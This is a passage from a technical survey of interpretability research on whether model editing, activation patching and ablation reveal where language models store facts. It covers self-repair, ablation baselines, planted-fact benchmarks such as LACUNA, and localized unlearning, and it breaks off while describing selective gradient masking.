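Editing the 16 selected heads this way worked about as well as applying the same training to the attention output matrices of the whole model. But random sets of 16 heads often did just as well, so this success doesn't show that truthfulness resides in the selected heads. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five matched the full training, though none of those five had an accurate probe. If the sample is representative, about 200 heads in the model could each be called the "location" of truthfulness.

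The single-head result is somewhat less local than it sounds, because $a$ can read the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, and only the writing is limited to one head. Truthfulness is also a general tendency, which many parts of a model might be able to shift. An edit to the Eiffel Tower's city must leave the Louvre's city unchanged, so fewer sites may allow it. Hase and colleagues' scores for GPT-J suggest that many still do, but nobody in either study searched for the best possible edit of one fact at random sites. The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so the probes may have found something real about how the model rates fixed answers, even though it gave no advantage in controlling what the model writes.

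### A path the model did not use

An edit can also work through a path that the model does not use in ordinary recall. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this for patching along a single direction and connects the result to rank-one edits.

Their smallest example is a network with one input $x$, three hidden neurons and one output $y$:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

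The input $x = 1$ stands for the Eiffel Tower and $x = -1$ for the Colosseum, while a positive $y$ means "Paris" and a negative $y$ means "Rome". Only the third neuron determines the output. The first neuron varies with the landmark but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Now patch from the tower's run into the Colosseum's run along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, which combines the first two neurons. The hidden states are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0, -1)$. Their components along that direction differ by $\sqrt2$, so the patch adds $(1, 1, 0)$ to the Colosseum's state:

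$$(-1, 0, -1) + (1, 1, 0) = (0, 1, -1), \qquad y = 2 - 1 = 1$$

The network answers "Paris". Patching either of the first two neurons alone would not change the answer, because the output ignores the first and the second is zero in both runs. Patching them together works because the first detects the landmark and the second changes the answer. Neuron 3 still has its value for the Colosseum.

Real MLP layers have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons and writes to a stream of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output. For the two-name task described earlier, Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find a direction in one MLP layer that would push the model towards the wrong name. Patching along it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. When they dropped the part of the direction that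 has no effect on the layer's output, patching removed 13.5%. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. In an appendix, they replaced the layer's weights with random matrices and still found a direction with an even stronger effect, so a patch can succeed in a layer that has learned nothing about names.

In GPT-2 XL, patching along certain directions made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Here too, the effect disappeared after removing the part of each direction that has no effect on the output by itself, and patching the whole layer did almost nothing.

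*From patches to edits.* A rank-one edit $W + a b^{\top}$ adds $(b \cdot x)\,a$ to the layer's output for activations $x$. Suppose an experimenter leaves the weights alone and instead subtracts $(v \cdot x)\,v$ from the activations. The output then changes by $-(v \cdot x)\,Wv$. The two interventions agree if $Wv$ points along $a$ and $-v \cdot x$ rises and falls with $b \cdot x$. Makelov and colleagues show that the best match has the form

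$$v = \alpha W^{+} a + u, \qquad W u = 0$$

where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$ and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first part writes the new city. The second part, $u$, writes nothing, so the experimenter can choose it freely to make $v$ respond to the tower. Makelov and colleagues report that such an intervention often comes close to a ROME edit. They conclude that rank-one edits should exist in many MLP layers, including layers that play no part in recalling the fact, which would explain what Hase and colleagues observed.

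In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these results as ordinary facts about distributed representations. They apply the same test to neuron 3, which everyone agrees is the working part of the small network. Part of neuron 3's direction also cannot affect the output, because a rise in neuron 3 can cancel a fall in neuron 2. Removing that part leaves only 20% of the patch's effect, so the correct explanation would fail the test.

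The 20% depends on keeping the remaining part at its reduced length. Patching along the whole line that this part spans, as Makelov and colleagues describe, restores the full effect. But so does patching along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, so in this network the test cannot distinguish the two directions. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels are arbitrary in so small an example, because rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

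Wu and colleagues also point out that the patch in the name task changed the model's final choice in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. They have a better objection to the factual experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. A direction fitted that way may only return the answer it was trained to return, so it should have to work on facts outside the training set. This is a fair criticism of the experiment as a way to find how a model represents cities. It also applies to ROME, which fits its value vector to one new fact at a time, and so gives another reason not to infer storage from a single successful edit.

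### Facts that should follow from the edit

If an edit replaced the model's record of where the tower is, the model should also now say that the tower is in Italy and that people near it mostly speak Italian. Researchers call these expected changes ripple effects. Makelov and colleagues cite two 2023 studies, by Cohen and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues, as evidence that editing one fact often fails to produce ripple effects.

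The failures have more than one possible cause. The model may store the tower's country separately from its city, in which case changing only the city is incomplete but accurate. The edit may also act too early. The prompt "The most famous tower built by Gustave Eiffel's company is in the city of" does not contain the name "Eiffel Tower", so the model has to work out which tower is meant before it can look up the city. If it identifies the tower only at layer 12, an edit at layer 6 is not triggered, because the key it depends on is not yet present. If the model then still answers "Paris", the city came from weights that the edit did not change, so the edited matrix was not the only source of the answer.

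*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) studies a model built to avoid the timing problem. The model has a separate memory, divided into experts, which it can read at more than one step. For each fact, one expert carried 93% to 98% of the weight in the memory read, and interventions on the wrong expert left recall intact. The paper then checks whether a two-step question uses the same expert when the fact is needed at the second step. An edit to that expert can count as an edit to the place that later reasoning will read only if it does. An ordinary transformer has different weights in every layer, so a fact needed at a later step may have to come from a later layer. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that edits carry over in some models and not in others, which also ties the spread of an edit to the model's structure.

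Successful ripple effects, where related answers change to match the edit, are better evidence than one changed answer, but an edit can produce them without changing the city stored for the Eiffel Tower. An edit that made the model treat the tower as the Colosseum would also make it answer that the tower is in Rome, that the country is Italy, and that the local language is Italian. But the model would then describe the tower as an ancient amphitheater too. The test therefore has to include facts that should stay the same, such as the tower's height and builder.

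### Edits that are hard to undo

The evidence so far suggests that a storage site has no special role in editing. Guo and colleagues give the best reason to think otherwise. They argue that location matters less for whether an edit works at first than for whether it lasts. An edit that only overrides "Paris" leaves the old answer in the network, and a different question or a little retraining may bring it out again. Changing the weights that supply "Paris" should prevent that.

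One study edited Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to associate each of 16 or 64 athletes with one of the two wrong sports. It compared edits to the fact-lookup layers with edits to components chosen by causal tracing or at random, using the same number of trainable parameters for all three. Other baselines trained all the MLP layers or the whole model. The lookup edits carried over better to multiple-choice questions and were harder to undo by retraining.

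Probes gave a possible reason. After edits guided by causal tracing, a probe could still read the athlete's original sport from the early layers with almost perfect accuracy, even though the model's answer had changed. After lookup edits, the original sport was much harder to read, and the new one appeared earlier. Guo and colleagues also trained masks that set selected weights to zero. With the other methods of choosing components, the masks removed a larger share of the parts that extract the answer than of the parts that look it up, so those edits seem to have blocked extraction of the answer while leaving its lookup intact.

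Guo and colleagues used probes to choose the lookup layers, so the probe result is not fully independent evidence. The relearning result avoids this problem, but it comes from one task. When they changed the sport of every athlete in one sport, all the edits were too easy to undo, since a model that relearns half of the basketball players can generalize to the rest. On CounterFact, none of the edited models relearned enough to allow a comparison. For those facts, the case for the lookup layers rests on better scores for multiple choice and paraphrases.

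An edit can also last for reasons other than where the fact was stored. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) notes that editing and unlearning studies report large advantages for sites chosen by studying a model's mechanisms, and proposes that this is because MLP circuits change less than attention circuits during further training. An edit to a part that changes little could last longer even if that part only passed the fact along.

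Newer studies that plant facts in known weights also differ in whether they tested recovery of the removed fact. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, found that unlearning in the true location gave no better balance between forgetting and retention than unlearning in a random one, but they did not test relearning. *LACUNA* (2026) tested whether removed information resurfaced and found that updates aimed at the planted site were better at preventing this. Both results are compatible with Guo and colleagues' account, in which targeting the right location matters only when someone tries to recover the old fact.

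### Controls for an edit

Suppose a researcher edits layer 15 so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then claims that layer 15 stored the tower's city. To support this claim, the researcher would need to compare layer 15 with other sites of the same size, searching equally thoroughly for the best edit at each. If editing layer 5 works just as well, the success at layer 15 is not evidence that layer 15 in particular stored the city. The researcher would also need to compare sites separately for each fact, because edit results averaged over many facts can match averaged tracing results even when the results for individual facts do not match.

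A second comparison could use an invented landmark, since the model has no record of what city it is in. The success rate of edits that assign it a city would show how well editing works when there is no stored fact to replace. Only success above that rate could count as evidence that the edited layer stored a fact. Makelov and colleagues did something similar in the name task by randomizing the layer's weights before editing, although in a factual task this may also disrupt the steps that lead up to recall.

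The researcher should also check that the edit acts through something the unedited model uses. If the activations that trigger the edit normally have no effect on the layer's output, or if patching the whole layer between the tower and Colosseum prompts leaves the answer unchanged, the edit has probably created a new path. This check should use several prompts, because a layer that looks inactive with one wording may affect the answer with another.

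Tests of what changed should include questions about the tower's country, prompts that identify the tower without naming it, and different question formats. The tower's height and builder should stay the same, and so should the Louvre's city. An edit that passes these tests has changed more than the reply to one prompt, but the old city may still be in the network. To check, the researcher can edit the cities of many unrelated landmarks, probe the layers for the original answers, then retrain the model on the true cities of half the landmarks and test it on the other half. Repeating the retraining after equally large edits at other sites gives a baseline for how much of the old information comes back. If much less comes back after edits at layer 15, and the other controls hold, the researcher has evidence that the original cities depended on that layer's weights. The model's first answer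 of "Rome" was not enough to show this.

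## Does ablation show where a fact was stored?

Ablation can mislead about where a fact was stored. It only removes things, so it avoids one problem with editing, which can put a new answer into weights that never held the old one. But suppose an experimenter removes layer 15 and the model can no longer complete "The Eiffel Tower is in". Layer 15 may not have held the city, because recall depends on many parts that hold no facts. If the model still answers "Paris", the layer may have held the city anyway, since other parts can supply the answer or make up for the loss.

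### Removing one part at a time

Suppose two components add to the score of "Paris", which must be at least 2 for "Paris" to beat "Rome". The table shows the score and the model's answer after each removal.

| Components removed | If each adds 3 | If each adds 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6, "Paris" | 3, "Paris" |
| One | 3, "Paris" | 1.5, "Rome" |
| Both | 0, "Rome" | 0, "Rome" |

When each component adds 3, either one is enough, so removing them one at a time makes both look irrelevant. When each adds 1.5, both are needed, so someone who tests only one will conclude that it stores the whole fact.

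Removing both components as well as each alone exposes the difference, but testing every combination of $n$ components takes $2^n$ runs. Two components need four runs, while the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small would need about $2 \times 10^{43}$. Even testing only the pairs of heads would take 10,296 runs.

Measuring the score instead of the answer is an easier way to handle this example. If each component adds 3 to the score, removing either one lowers it by 3, so the loss is visible even though the answer stays the same. This works only if the contributions add together and the remaining component's contribution does not change when the other is removed.

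### Patching and ablation measure different things

Even when contributions do simply add up, patching and ablation can disagree about the same component. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for an idealized network that chooses between two answers. Let $s(x)$ be the margin, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Let $c_i(x)$ be what component $i$ adds to it on prompt $x$, and $s_0(x)$ everything else:

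$$s(x) = s_0(x) + \sum_i c_i(x)$$

Let $E$ be the prompt about the Eiffel Tower and $C$ the prompt about the Colosseum. In the Colosseum run, patching in component $i$ from the Eiffel Tower run changes the margin by $c_i(E) - c_i(C)$, while ablating the component changes it by $-c_i(C)$. Patching therefore measures the difference between the component's contributions on the two prompts, and ablation measures its contribution on the Colosseum prompt alone, so the size of one effect does not limit the size of the other.

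Khemais constructs cases in which patching any one component changes the answer but ablating any one does not. In the smallest case, two components each add 1 to the margin on the tower prompt and −0.5 on the Colosseum prompt, and $s_0$ is zero. The margins are 2 and −1, so the model answers both prompts correctly. Patching either component into the Colosseum run raises the margin from −1 to 0.5, and the answer becomes "Paris". Ablating either one raises it only to −0.5, and the answer stays "Rome". An experimenter would therefore report two storage sites using only patching but none using only ablation.

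The opposite mismatch follows from the same two formulas. A component that adds −3 on both prompts has no contrast, so patching it changes nothing. Ablating it in the Colosseum run raises the margin from −1 to 2, and the model wrongly places the Colosseum in Paris. The component was necessary for the right answer but did not distinguish between the two landmarks.

The theory takes its name from a second theorem, about ablating a whole set of components. Both prompts end up at the midpoint of their original margins if and only if the ablation subtracts equal and opposite amounts from the two margins and the remaining components do not distinguish the prompts. If the margins were 4 and −2, both become 1, and the model answers "Paris" for both the tower and the Colosseum. The answer for the tower is still correct, even though the model has lost everything that distinguished the two landmarks.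 A correct answer after ablation is therefore weak evidence that the fact is intact, unless the experimenter also asks about landmarks in other cities.

For a single component, ablating weights is no more direct evidence of storage than ablating activations. Khemais proves that deleting a direction from the component's output matrix produces the same values throughout the network as deleting that direction from the component's output while the model runs. Zeroing layer 15's output weights therefore cannot reveal more about storage than zeroing the layer's output on the same prompts.

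These are theorems about an idealized network, and the experiments in the same paper use only small transformers trained on made-up lookup tasks. In one experiment, patching a single MLP output switched the answer in 85% of cases, but ablating the weights that produce it left 57% of answers correct. The conditions for collapse, relaxed to allow some error, held in only 10% of the cases tested. Khemais also withdrew a cutoff that had seemed to show when the idealized model predicts a real network well. It had separated the first 14 ablations cleanly but failed when the set grew to 39.

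In a companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), Khemais tested a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the two-name task described earlier. The effects of patching and ablating the same components differed in all five test cases, by 0.22 to 0.85 on a scale where 1 is full recovery of the original margin. Ablation brought the two prompts' margins much closer together in four cases but only slightly closer in the fifth. Neither paper tests the recall of facts.

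The idealized model is not enough to explain the effect of one attention head in GPT-2 small. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports patching this head in both directions on the two-name task. Restoring it alone in a corrupted run raised the margin by 2.58, while corrupting it alone in an intact run lowered the margin by 0.29. Both changes measure the same contrast, so they would be equal if contributions simply added up. The head's effect must therefore depend on the state of the rest of the network.

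### How later layers make up for a loss

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this dependence during factual recall, using a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts from CounterFact. For each layer, they compared a direct effect with a total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it would be expected to be at least as large because removing a layer can also disrupt the layers above it.

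The later layers compensated in two ways. In McGrath and colleagues' examples, ablating one attention layer made another, slightly later one contribute more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If an attention layer adds 3 to the logit of "Paris", removing it would then lower that logit by only 0.9.

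Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models also compensate when a single attention head is ablated, on ordinary text and in several model families. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as repair. The amount of repair varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head. No standard correction can therefore recover the head's original contribution from the measured drop.

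One early explanation for why a model would be robust to damage that never occurs in use was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled it out as a necessary cause, because their model was trained without it. They conjecture that training may occasionally break parts of a network, which would favor robustness, but they did not test this. Other explanations do not assume that the robustness developed as protection against damage.

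Part of the repair comes from normalization, which divides the final residual stream by a number proportional to its length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so ablating the head shortens the stream, and dividing by a smaller number magnifies what is left. If the correct token has a logit of 15, a 2% increase in scale adds 0.3, which offsets more than half the loss from removing a head that contributed 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for about 30% of the repair they measured.

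Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of what looks like repair after an ablation comes from the loss of an opposing effect that was already present. Suppose one neuron adds 4 to the margin of "Paris", and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1.5. Removing the first neuron also removes the subtraction it triggered, so the margin falls by 2.5 instead of 4, even though no backup has switched on and the network holds no second copy of the fact.

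Ahmad and colleagues studied four models that judged whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the effect on the verdict. They varied the signal in these neurons and measured how 81 later components responded. Of the 68 that responded reliably, 52 pushed against the signal. That proportion may not hold elsewhere, because they had selected components that write words related to truth or falsity. The task also measures how a model reports a judgment, not where it stores the fact itself.

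Some components do seem to become important only after others are removed. In the two-name task, three attention heads in GPT-2 small contribute heavily to writing the correct name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three changed the margin, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing eight known backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects of all eleven heads would predict. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one backup head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the main heads were removed, but three others, which behave much like the main heads, had about the same effect either way.

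If the network still answers "Paris" after an ablation, it may have a second record of the fact, or a second route to the same record, as Hochman and colleagues' alternative recall paths might be. The ablation may also have removed something that was suppressing the answer, or the network may have amplified the remaining signal. Only the first of these possibilities implies that the network stores the fact twice.

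### What the experimenter puts in the gap

The result of an ablation can depend on the replacement value. Suppose a component adds 5 to the margin of "Paris" over "Rome" on the tower prompt, 4 on average over many landmarks, and 1 on the Colosseum prompt. The rest of the network contributes −2.

| Replacement | Margin on the tower prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | "Paris" |
| Zero | −2 | "Rome" |
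| Average over landmarks | 2 | "Paris" |
| Value on the Colosseum prompt | −1 | "Rome" |

The component would contribute four of its five points for a typical landmark, so only one is specific to the tower. Zeroing the component removes all five, so the loss of "Paris" is little evidence about this fact in particular. Substituting the average removes only the tower's one point. Substituting the Colosseum's value removes information about the tower but adds information about a different landmark, which may itself do harm.

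Li and Janson measured this added harm, the spoofing described earlier, by replacing each component's output with the constant that did the least damage across a set of prompts. On the two-name task in GPT-2 small, this constant did 11.1% as much damage for the median component as zeroing, 33.0% as much as the average and 17.7% as much as the value from a random other prompt. All four replacements remove all the information the component could convey about the particular prompt, so most of the damage from the usual methods must come from the replacement rather than from the loss of that information. The method needs a varied set of prompts because a constant fitted to the tower prompt alone could supply "Paris" and make the component look irrelevant.

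Zeroing can make a useful component look harmful. Rushing and Nanda zeroed a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where only the final normalization could change in response. On some tokens the correct logit rose, although the head had been adding to it. Ahmad and colleagues describe zero, average and other-prompt ablation as doses of different and unknown sizes, which would explain why the three methods can give different results for the same component.

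Disagreement between ablation methods can help show what a component does. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) compared zeroing a component's output with swapping in its output from another CounterFact prompt. If swapping does more harm, the component probably carries content that later layers use. If zeroing does more harm, the network may need the component mainly to keep working normally. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP layer at the last token ranked ninth of 24 components by zeroing but first by the paired comparison. On the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", swapping in that layer's output from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival moved "Yahoo" from first to 95th in the model's predictions.

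That layer seems mostly to convey what kind of answer the prompt requires, and apparently not the fact itself. The effect of the swap fell from 0.214 to 0.081 on the researchers' scale when the two prompts were about the same relation but different subjects, and only to 0.172 when they were about the same subject but different relations. Replacing the layer can stop the model from recalling the tower's city by turning a question about location into a different question.

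### When general damage looks like one lost fact

An ablation that harms every fact equally can still appear to erase only one. Suppose that, for every landmark, it lowers the correct city's margin over the next most likely answer by 3. If that margin started at 2 for the Eiffel Tower and 5 for the Louvre, the model loses the tower's city and keeps the Louvre's. An experimenter who counts correct answers would report a specific effect, even though the two facts differed only in how sure the model was of them before the ablation.

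The comparison should therefore use facts with similar starting margins and report how far each margin moved. It should also include facts whose answer is a city other than Paris, because a model that now answers "Paris" to every question about location will still get the Louvre right. Testing the model on ordinary text without facts also helps check for general damage. Lesion studies in animals need similar controls.

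Even an ablation that passes all these controls may have removed only the address for the tower's city, and not the stored city itself.

### Removing parts together, and by degrees

Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in an intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from a part that does nothing. Either can be removed without any effect. Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of main components. The score is the growth in the candidate's effect:

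$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ without the main set} \;-\; \text{effect of removing } u \text{ with it}$$

This takes two runs per candidate and two shared ones, far fewer than testing every combination would. In the two-name task, the score ranked a known backup head above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. But the experimenter has to know the main components first. In factual recall, the parts this method finds taking over from one another could be two records of the city or two routes to one record.

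Adding more components to an ablation does not always increase the damage. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the 26 heads known to take part in the two-name task, the margin fell by 4.75, but when they corrupted all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped the intact model but pushed it toward the wrong name once the 26 were corrupted. So an experimenter who removes a large group of layers and sees recall survive can't conclude that the group held nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues' adversarial ablation partly addresses this problem by searching for the most damaging combination, though the search can miss it.

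A joint ablation also needs a comparison with other sites, because removing several parts at once is likely to disrupt something. Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the real set in depth, in damage to the task and in how far they changed the model's output. Removing these matched sets did not expose the backups, and the ranking fell to 40%, below the 50% expected by chance. Matching makes this a much stricter control than choosing heads at random, since most random heads do little when removed.

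The equivalent test for a fact would be to ablate layer 15 and, separately, other sites whose ablation does as much general damage, then check whether only ablating layer 15 affects the model's recall of the tower's city. If so, the layer has a special role in recalling that fact, though it need not store the city.

Varying the strength of an ablation gives more information than removing a part completely. A backup that switches on when a signal is lost should contribute a constant amount until some threshold and then more, while a counterweight should respond in proportion from the start. Ahmad and colleagues fitted straight lines to the components' responses at three signal strengths: the normal value, a neutral midpoint and the value on the opposite statement. The lines predicted the responses at two intermediate strengths with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. The responses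 leveled off beyond the opposite statement's value, so the lines hold only between the two statements' values.

The same approach could test whether the model's preference for "Paris" declines steadily as layer 15's signal weakens, or collapses when the whole network begins to fail. A steady decline at mild strengths, with other landmarks unaffected, would make general damage an unlikely explanation. But the curve would look the same whether the layer's weights supply the city or the layer only passes it on.

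## Tests on models whose storage site is known

In an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance which weights hold a fact, which makes an edit or an ablation harder to interpret. Comparing one localization method with another doesn't help much. Causal tracing and a neuron search might both point to layer 15 because both respond to parts that pass the fact along without storing it. *LACUNA* calls this kind of check circular, since it measures only whether two methods agree. Some researchers therefore plant new information in weights they choose and test whether a method can find those weights.

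### Planting sentences in chosen neurons

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) trained language models on 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models had previously been trained only on older text. For each sentence, they took a separate copy of the model, picked 1% of its MLP neurons at random, and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the model had memorized the sentence. They then ran five localization methods, each of which selected 1% of the neurons in every layer.

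The Hard Concrete and Slimming methods come from research on shrinking networks. Both train a mask that switches off as many neurons as possible while the model still reproduces the sentence. Zero-out ablates one neuron at a time. Integrated gradients is the method used to identify knowledge neurons, and Activations multiplies a neuron's activation by the length of its output vector. The table gives the percentage of planted neurons that each method found.

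| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | Pythia (2.8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5 | 29.7 | 34.3 |
| Slimming | 48.1 | 19.3 | 37.0 |
| Zero-out | 24.9 | 4.1 | 10.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5 | 4.3 | 11.6 |
| Activations | 3.0 | 2.1 | 7.8 |
| Random choice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Every method beat chance, but even the best missed about half of the planted neurons in the smallest model and more in the others. Zero-out did poorly in GPT-2 XL, as one would expect of a method that removes one neuron at a time, because about 3,000 neurons together store each sentence in that model and removing one changes little. When Chang and colleagues planted each sentence in only 0.1% of the neurons, zero-out found 14.3% of them.

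They also tested the methods on passages that models had memorized in ordinary training, where nobody knows the true site. For each passage, they removed the neurons that a method identified and checked how much of the passage the model could still recite. Removing the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete identified in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters made it forget 57.7% of the passage's tokens on average. But all the methods had trouble erasing one passage without damaging others, so the neurons they found were not specific to one memory.

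### How LACUNA plants personal data

*LACUNA*, released in 2026, applies the idea to unlearning. Its developers divided 1,200 profiles of invented people, with details such as email addresses and birth cities, into six groups. They gave each group its own mask, a random 5% of the eligible weights, and the masks do not overlap. All weights are eligible except those in the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two transformer blocks.

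They then continued the training of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and text about the profiles. When the training text concerned a person in group $g$, they multiplied the gradient by that group's mask. For a plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$, the update to weight $i$ is

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, m_i^{(g)} \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial \theta_i}$$

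where $m_i^{(g)}$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it. Ordinary text updated every weight. Three groups became the forget set, which unlearning methods have to remove, and three became the retain set. The forget set therefore occupies 15% of the eligible weights.

The planted models scored close to the originals, and to models trained on the same mixture without masks, on four standard tests of general ability. The largest difference was 4%, for the 7B model on one test. Masking made memorization harder, especially for birth cities, so the final test set includes only details that a model could reproduce when asked. Masks covering 1% or 2% of the weights were too small for either model to memorize the profiles reliably. A classifier trained to spot the masked weights from their statistics did little better than guessing, so these weights have no obvious signature that a method could exploit.

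### Measuring precision

The precision score compares the weights that an unlearning method changes with the weights in the forget mask. Each weight is scored by how strongly the method acted on it, which in the simplest version is the size of the change. Another version gives higher scores to changes that reverse the planting, so a weight that rose during planting and fell during unlearning scores higher than one that rose both times. The precision score is then the AUC, the probability that a random weight inside the mask scores higher than a random weight outside it. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The developers computed several versions and reported the best one for each method.

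The tests covered three unlearning methods. AlphaEdit builds on ROME and MEMIT. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to change, and SimNPO trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely, without choosing a site. A fourth method, OracleGrad, receives the true forget mask and changes only the weights inside it, to raise the model's error on the forget set and lower its error on the retain set. The table shows the results for email addresses in the 1B model. Exact memorization is the share of the correct answer's tokens that the model still predicts.

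| Method | Precision (AUC) | Exact memorization, forget set (%) | Exact memorization, retain set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 |

SimNPO removed most of the email addresses, although the weights it changed had almost no relation to the mask, so a method can suppress an answer without targeting the weights that store it. SimNPO also harmed general ability more than OracleGrad did. After email addresses were unlearned in the 7B model, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell by 28.8 points with SimNPO and 1.5 points with OracleGrad.

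The scores near 0.5 are weaker evidence about localization methods than they seem. A mask of scattered single weights includes about the same share of every large matrix, so finding the right layer or matrix does not raise the score. A rank-one edit can't match such a mask, because the change to each weight is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. AlphaEdit's developers chose which layers to edit based on earlier work, and *LACUNA* reused that choice without running causal tracing, so AlphaEdit's score does not test whether tracing can find a planted fact.

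OracleGrad is highly precise by design, because it can't change anything outside the mask. The developers also tried to recover the removed data, which is a more informative test. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on questions about other invented people, then counted how many of the 100 forgotten profiles leaked in 200 attempts. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many profiles, SimNPO fewer and OracleGrad the fewest. But SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad for phone numbers and driver's licenses, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model.

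OracleGrad also differs from the other methods in its training objective and in how many weights it can change. Any of these differences could explain why its removals lasted. Running the same objective on a random mask of the same size would isolate the effect of location, but *LACUNA* does not report this control.

### The same method at the right and wrong sites

Lee and colleagues ran that control on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B but did not test recovery. They used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors that Kwon and colleagues also used to test their memory traces. They treated a tenth of it as the material to forget.

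They first used three attribution methods to select 10% of the MLP output vectors each, and applied the same unlearning procedure to each selection. They then plotted forgetting against retention at many strengths of unlearning and measured the area under the curve. On Llama, randomly selected vectors scored 0.529, slightly above all three methods, which scored between 0.491 and 0.525. The gap was larger on OLMo2, where random vectors scored 0.582 and the three methods scored at most 0.542.

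The attribution methods might have chosen the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues controlled which vectors were used to store the material. They trained each model on nine tenths of it, then taught the model the remaining tenth by changing only a random 10% of its output vectors. They then tried to make the model unlearn that tenth by changing either the same vectors or an equally large random set of other vectors. With one common unlearning method on Llama, the same vectors scored 0.619 and the other set scored 0.625. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, none of the 16 differences was statistically significant (all $p > 0.3$).

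The final experiment is harder to dismiss. It trained the vectors to reproduce the MLP outputs that each layer had before the planting, rather than training them on the model's answers. Changing the wrong vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the planted ones.

A case with two neurons shows how this is possible. Suppose neurons A and B both have an activation of 1 on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and planting the fact adds 3 to A's contribution to the logit of "Paris". Subtracting 3 from A's contribution removes the fact. Subtracting 3 from B's contribution instead gives exactly the same layer output on this prompt, but leaves the planted change in A. If later training halves B's activation on the prompt, the net addition to the logit becomes $3 - 1.5 = 1.5$ and part of the fact returns, whereas none of it would return if the experimenter had corrected A.

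Unlearning at the wrong site can therefore work as well at first as unlearning at the right one, but be easier to undo, as Guo and colleagues argued for edits. However, neither Lee and colleagues nor *LACUNA* applied the same unlearning objective to planted and random sites and then tried to recover the data.

*Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, 2025) describes a method that fine-tunes only the parameters it identifies as critical, and reports a better balance between unlearning and accuracy than earlier methods. This result does not show that the chosen parameters held the data, because a good choice of parameters can also make training more efficient or less damaging.

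### Training a model so that knowledge can be removed

Planting can also be a practical tool. If developers could confine what a model learns about a subject to known weights during training, they could delete that knowledge later without searching for it.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve some attention heads and MLP neurons for the unwanted subject. Their method, selective gradient masking, treats training text in three ways:

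- Text labeled as belonging to the subject updates only the reserved weights.
- Text labeled as safe passes through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- Unlabeled text updates everything.

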